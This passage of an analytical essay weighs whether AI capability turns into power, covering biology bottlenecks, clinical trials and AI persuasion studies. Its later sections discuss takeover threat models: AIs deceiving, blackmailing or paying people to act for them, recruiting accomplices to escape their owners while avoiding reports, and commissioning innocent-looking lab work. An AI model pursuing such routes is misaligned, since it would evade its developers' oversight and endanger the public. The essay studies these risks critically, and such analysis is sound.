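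In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). To learn what the enzymes do, somebody has to make them in a laboratory, put them into cells and watch what happens. Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

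### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, offered a way to think about such differences in October 2024. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and one that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes asking the same about intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He lists five things that can limit the answer:

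- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people age at their own pace
- the need for data, above all clean data that isolate one effect from thousands of others
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems very hard to predict or control
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, which nobody can get round

Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who doubts that superhuman intelligence makes sense, similarly writes that "intelligences are only one factor in progress". Amodei agrees, but he still expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. By "geniuses" he means AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he repeats in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

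He starts by claiming that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of biology's progress. He thinks cleverer researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, for three reasons. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the projects were cheap and unfashionable. Many of the discoveries could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

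The CRISPR example is weaker than it sounds. In 1987 researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA and had no idea what they were for. In 2005 others found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, a discovery that was possible only because databases by then held enough viral DNA. In 2007 an experiment on yoghurt bacteria confirmed that the system protects against viruses, and in 2012 biochemists showed how to aim it at a chosen stretch of DNA. A genius in 1987 could have avoided some of the delay but not most of those experiments. Amodei's evidence about repeat discoverers is also ambiguous, since a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students for the next.

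By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if at least 90 per cent of the time goes to things that intelligence can shorten or avoid. A hundredfold speed-up needs at least 99 per cent. Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment need a certain number of tries, each of which takes a certain time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since many discoveries are independent and researchers could pursue them at the same time.

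He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Some standard statistics support him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, a trial needs about

16 × (σ/Δ)²

patients in each group, where Δ is the average benefit and σ is how much patients vary. If the benefit is a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 patients. If it is four-fifths of σ, 25 are enough. Safety is a different matter. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand, a trial needs about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works, and a side effect that takes five years to appear takes five years to find.

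Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one complained that he seems to assume that for five to ten years there would be a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest humans and perhaps a hundred times faster, and gives no reason why they would not become radically smarter. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. He may be right about biology, where experiments soon limit progress, but it doesn't follow for AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

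### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the property that matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They argue that people gained most of their power from tools and institutions, and will gain more from AI. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, and many of the limits on its power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

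Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at every stage between a new method and a changed society. Companies have to turn the method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also find that the parts of a job that AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped up whatever was easy to speed up. If AI lets lawyers write twice as many documents, the only result may be that the other side's lawyers have to do the same.

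In a World Bank talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. In chess people lack computing power, in writing the room for improvement is limited, and in medical research nobody has the knowledge yet. He concludes that "most tasks aren't like chess". Microsoft's study suggests that diagnosis is more like chess than he might have expected. The knowledge was already in the medical literature, and the physicians could look things up, but they could not apply all of it to one patient. Other professions may have just as much unnoticed room for improvement.

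Narayanan and Kapoor's essay cites self-driving cars, which took two decades to develop because companies could not put unsafe cars on the road to learn. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence within about a decade, replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently machines learn rather than a law of nature. This is a good point, although a teenager starts with sixteen years' experience of seeing and moving. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* goes further, arguing that AI that is superhuman at AI research could invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, and that companies could then collect the data for most jobs in a few months.

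The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy AI systems that predict sepsis, but many doctors began consulting ChatGPT without asking anyone. AI companies, governments and armies could adopt new systems faster still. The group adds that once companies have a superintelligence, they can use it to get bureaucracies to cut red tape. That may happen, but the argument assumes the influence over people that it is supposed to establish.

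Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome external bottlenecks, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think such disputes are mostly about how people picture the history of technology and only partly about technical facts. That fits the argument over electricity and decades fairly well, but it fits the argument over bottlenecks less well because anyone with access to a company's records could measure how much of a drug programme goes to thinking and how many trials fail for avoidable reasons.

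The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), separates capability from power in another way. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Like Katja Grace, Patel thinks power depends heavily on other people's trust. He expects that automated companies will outcompete everyone by ordinary commercial means, not that one AI will outwit the world.

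All of this describes technology that people choose to adopt. Customers' habits, professional rules and procurement committees would slow down a company that sells AI to hospitals, but not an AI that had broken into a hospital's computers. Only the physical limits apply to both.

### Robots, simulations and better experiments

How firm those limits are depends on what slows an experiment down. Robots help when the delay comes from waiting for a technician. A laboratory that runs day and night operates 168 hours a week instead of 40, so those steps can go about four times faster, and a company with enough money can build a hundred such laboratories. But human cells in a dish still take roughly a day to divide.

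More equipment can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose that one of a million genetic changes causes some effect. An experiment takes a week and can show whether a given group of changes includes the one responsible. Someone who tests half of the remaining candidates each week needs 20 weeks, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments at once, the sort of parallel work Amodei has in mind, finishes in three weeks. Each week it splits the remaining candidates into 100 groups and keeps the group that shows the effect. Finishing in one week would take a million experiments at once, 10,000 times as many.

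Simulation could in principle replace the experiment. Naam is sceptical, because computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, and chemists still cannot make exact predictions. The equation that governs a molecule involves three coordinates for every electron. A water molecule has ten electrons, so it has thirty coordinates, and a table with only ten possible values for each would need 10³⁰ entries. Chemists therefore use approximations, which are faster but sometimes wrong.

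Machine learning has since made it possible to avoid part of this problem. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without simulating folding, and Amodei cites its success where decades of physical modelling had fallen short. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent half a century determining. Nobody has comparable data on how the human body responds to new molecules, so building a simulated patient good enough to replace a trial would first require a vast number of measurements on real patients.

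Choosing a cleverer measurement sometimes speeds up research. In the 1990s, doctors testing HIV drugs began to measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting to see which patients fell ill or died, and trials that would have lasted years took months. But a substitute measurement can mislead. Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart-attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. When researchers compared deaths in a trial in 1989, patients on two of the drugs were dying more than twice as often as those on a placebo. The reasoning for using the drugs was sensible, and most cardiologists had believed it. A much better mind might have foreseen the result, but it would have needed facts about the heart that nobody had yet collected.

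Many delays in medicine exist to protect patients, and an AI indifferent to people's safety could ignore those delays. It would still have to wait for cells to grow and hide its failures as well as its successes. It would also need a laboratory. Amodei suggests that an AI without robots could tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. That would work as long as people were willing to do what it asked.

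## Persuasion experiments: whether ability gives power over people

An AI that runs experiments through human assistants needs their cooperation, which Pinker regards as a serious weakness. In *Popular Science* he wrote that without human cooperation, even an AI that wanted power "would remain an impotent brain in a vat". He recalled HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which an astronaut disables with a screwdriver.

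The usual answer is that AIs without bodies could recruit people to act for them, as Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. They might deceive or blackmail people, or honestly promise to treat their helpers well once the AIs were in charge. They could also earn money by trading or inventing things, and have helpers rent servers and buy property. Since the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities might not notice that AIs were using it.

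Karnofsky imagines several hundred million AIs that are about as capable as people, and he doesn't assume they have superhuman charm. He expects companies to use them throughout the economy because it is profitable. Pinker's image looks dated in this respect, because companies already let AI agents work on their computers with little supervision. People have thus cooperated a good deal without any AI having to persuade them. An AI would still need persuasion or payment to get help that its owners would refuse. Social manipulation is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and researchers have now compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people are.

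### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The other party was a human or an AI, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many points further participants moved towards the persuader's side than the control group did.

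The human persuaders could win prizes, of up to £1,000 for everyone except the untrained members of the public, and most had time to prepare:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
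| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, and a say in choosing the issues | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Instructions to argue from facts | about 13 |

During the coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance.

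The elite debaters, who had competed for nearly nine years on average, moved people only 3.6 points further than members of the public who had not prepared. Skill made less difference here than it does in chess, where a champion would beat the same members of the public every time.

The AI's lead came largely from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

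An AI's lead is real because it doesn't need to write slowly, but people can read only so fast. Tripling the number of claims added about four points. Tripling it again might add another four, but at the same density each message would be about 900 words long. Six such messages would take more than 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and many people would give up. To go much further, an AI would have to find better arguments.

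In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Typing may have handicapped the canvassers, who usually meet people in person, but a threefold difference is large.

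### Size, training and facts

If persuasion grew quickly with general ability, future systems could be far more persuasive than these. An earlier and much larger study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured what makes a chatbot persuasive. The team had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. These are the gains from various changes, in points on the same kind of scale:

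| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the 2024 version, at the same estimated size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | 0.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to be persuasive | 2.3 |
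| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this help, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Persuasion rose much more slowly with model size, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, adding ten points through size alone would take about two million times as much. That estimate comes from models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and persuasion.

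The density of factual claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among the companies' own models. Accuracy fell as density rose. When the team told the 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, since telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive.

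These results partially support Pinker's task-specific view, because training and instructions aimed at persuasion mattered more than a tenfold increase in model size. But a chatbot that can produce relevant facts on 707 issues draws on very broad knowledge, which is hard to describe as a gadget for one domain. Persuasiveness does seem to grow with general ability, but slowly. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who started out opposed, and nobody knows how much larger the effect could get.

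### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk for pay, and most people don't spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot. A chatbot that raises politics uninvited also attracts attention. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, and this soon made the news.

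*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a subtler approach. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked. They secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

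If the final survey had been a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the single open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of covert argument by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A finer measure combining three questions showed a very small effect, though.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue for basic income, which came up in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Still, 40 per cent never encountered it. When the chatbot raised the subject, its sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who gave the chatbot more openings heard more of its arguments but were no more persuaded.

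They did notice something, as they were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to see theirs as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. In the open conversation, people could tell quite easily that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. An AI therefore doesn't have to hide its purpose to be persuasive, at least on a question like this one, but it does need people's attention.

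The contrast between 1 and 21 points is partly due to timing, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and such effects fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. When the researchers gave the donors another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave.

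A determined company could do more than this experiment, which used deliberately restrained instructions and a model that was not specially trained for persuasion. But Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few people have firm views, and they expect even smaller effects in a major election. An outsider could also catch a biased chatbot by regularly asking it the same questions and watching for changes in its answers.

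### Asking for more than a pound

Persuading people to give 21 pence more to charity is very different from persuading them to help an AI escape its owners. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of human behaviour is random from a persuader's point of view, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They also criticised an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because many people donate to charity without any pressure. The same criticism applies to the £1 experiment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, expects evidence to refute their prediction. The donation result slightly supports the reply, because the AI clearly beat professionals at getting people to give money, but the sums were too small to settle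 the matter.

Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could talk someone into handing over their savings, but human fraudsters of ordinary intelligence regularly do this. Their victims usually believe they are helping themselves, for example by moving money out of a bank account that a caller says is under attack. A persuader who can change what people believe about their interests doesn't need to make them knowingly act against those interests. But fraudsters fail with most of the people they approach, and an AI that succeeded three times as often might still fail with most of them.

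Real attempts at persuasion also face competition. Nobody argued the other side in these experiments, whereas elections and trials have advocates for both. If both sides used equally good AI, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could then go to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Someone an AI tried to recruit could ask a friend or another AI for advice. People may also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-written, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far.

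### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

Chaos may limit manipulation, as it limits forecasts of pinball and the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a superintelligence that simulates a person's brain, tests many messages on the copy, and sends the person the one that works best. Some brain activity is chaotic, and tiny differences in it can grow large in less than a second, so the copy could soon respond differently from the person, however accurate it was at the start. For longer forecasts, rules of thumb about how people behave might work better than a detailed simulation, as averages do for the weather. AI Impacts concludes that the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing by humans, but had not yet done so.

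The chatbot that chose among 12 drafts was a crude version of this scheme. Choosing among drafts gained only about 0.6 points with the companies' own models, much less than with the open ones, and using more information about the individual added even less. These modest gains fit the argument from chaos, though the models had little information about each person beyond their age, politics and stated reasons. A system with access to ten years of a person's email might do better.

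A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* accepted that nobody could forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but called this "a crazy thing to expect anyway". A persuader who wants to influence large numbers of people only needs to predict averages. If each of 1,000 people has a 21 per cent chance of changing sides after a conversation, the number who change will almost certainly be between 170 and 250, even though nobody can say which people they will be. A persuader can also adjust to each reply during a conversation.

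Averages are less helpful to an AI that needs secret accomplices. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to help an AI escape. If it approached 3,000 people, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one accomplice. But if one person in 100 reported the approach, it could expect about 30 reports, and the chance that nobody reported it would be less than one in a trillion. Fraudsters survive far more reports than this because the police can't pursue every report. But an AI's developer could switch it off, as long as it still ran only on the developer's computers and somebody took the reports seriously.

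An AI could avoid being reported by most people if it paid them for something that looked innocent. In Yudkowsky's story about the vials, the person who mixes them doesn't have to know what they are for. Laboratories, freelancers and warehouses routinely work for strangers. None of the experiments tested this route, which depends more on how carefully firms check their customers than on changing anyone's mind. Many companies that make DNA to order, for example, screen both the sequence and the buyer.
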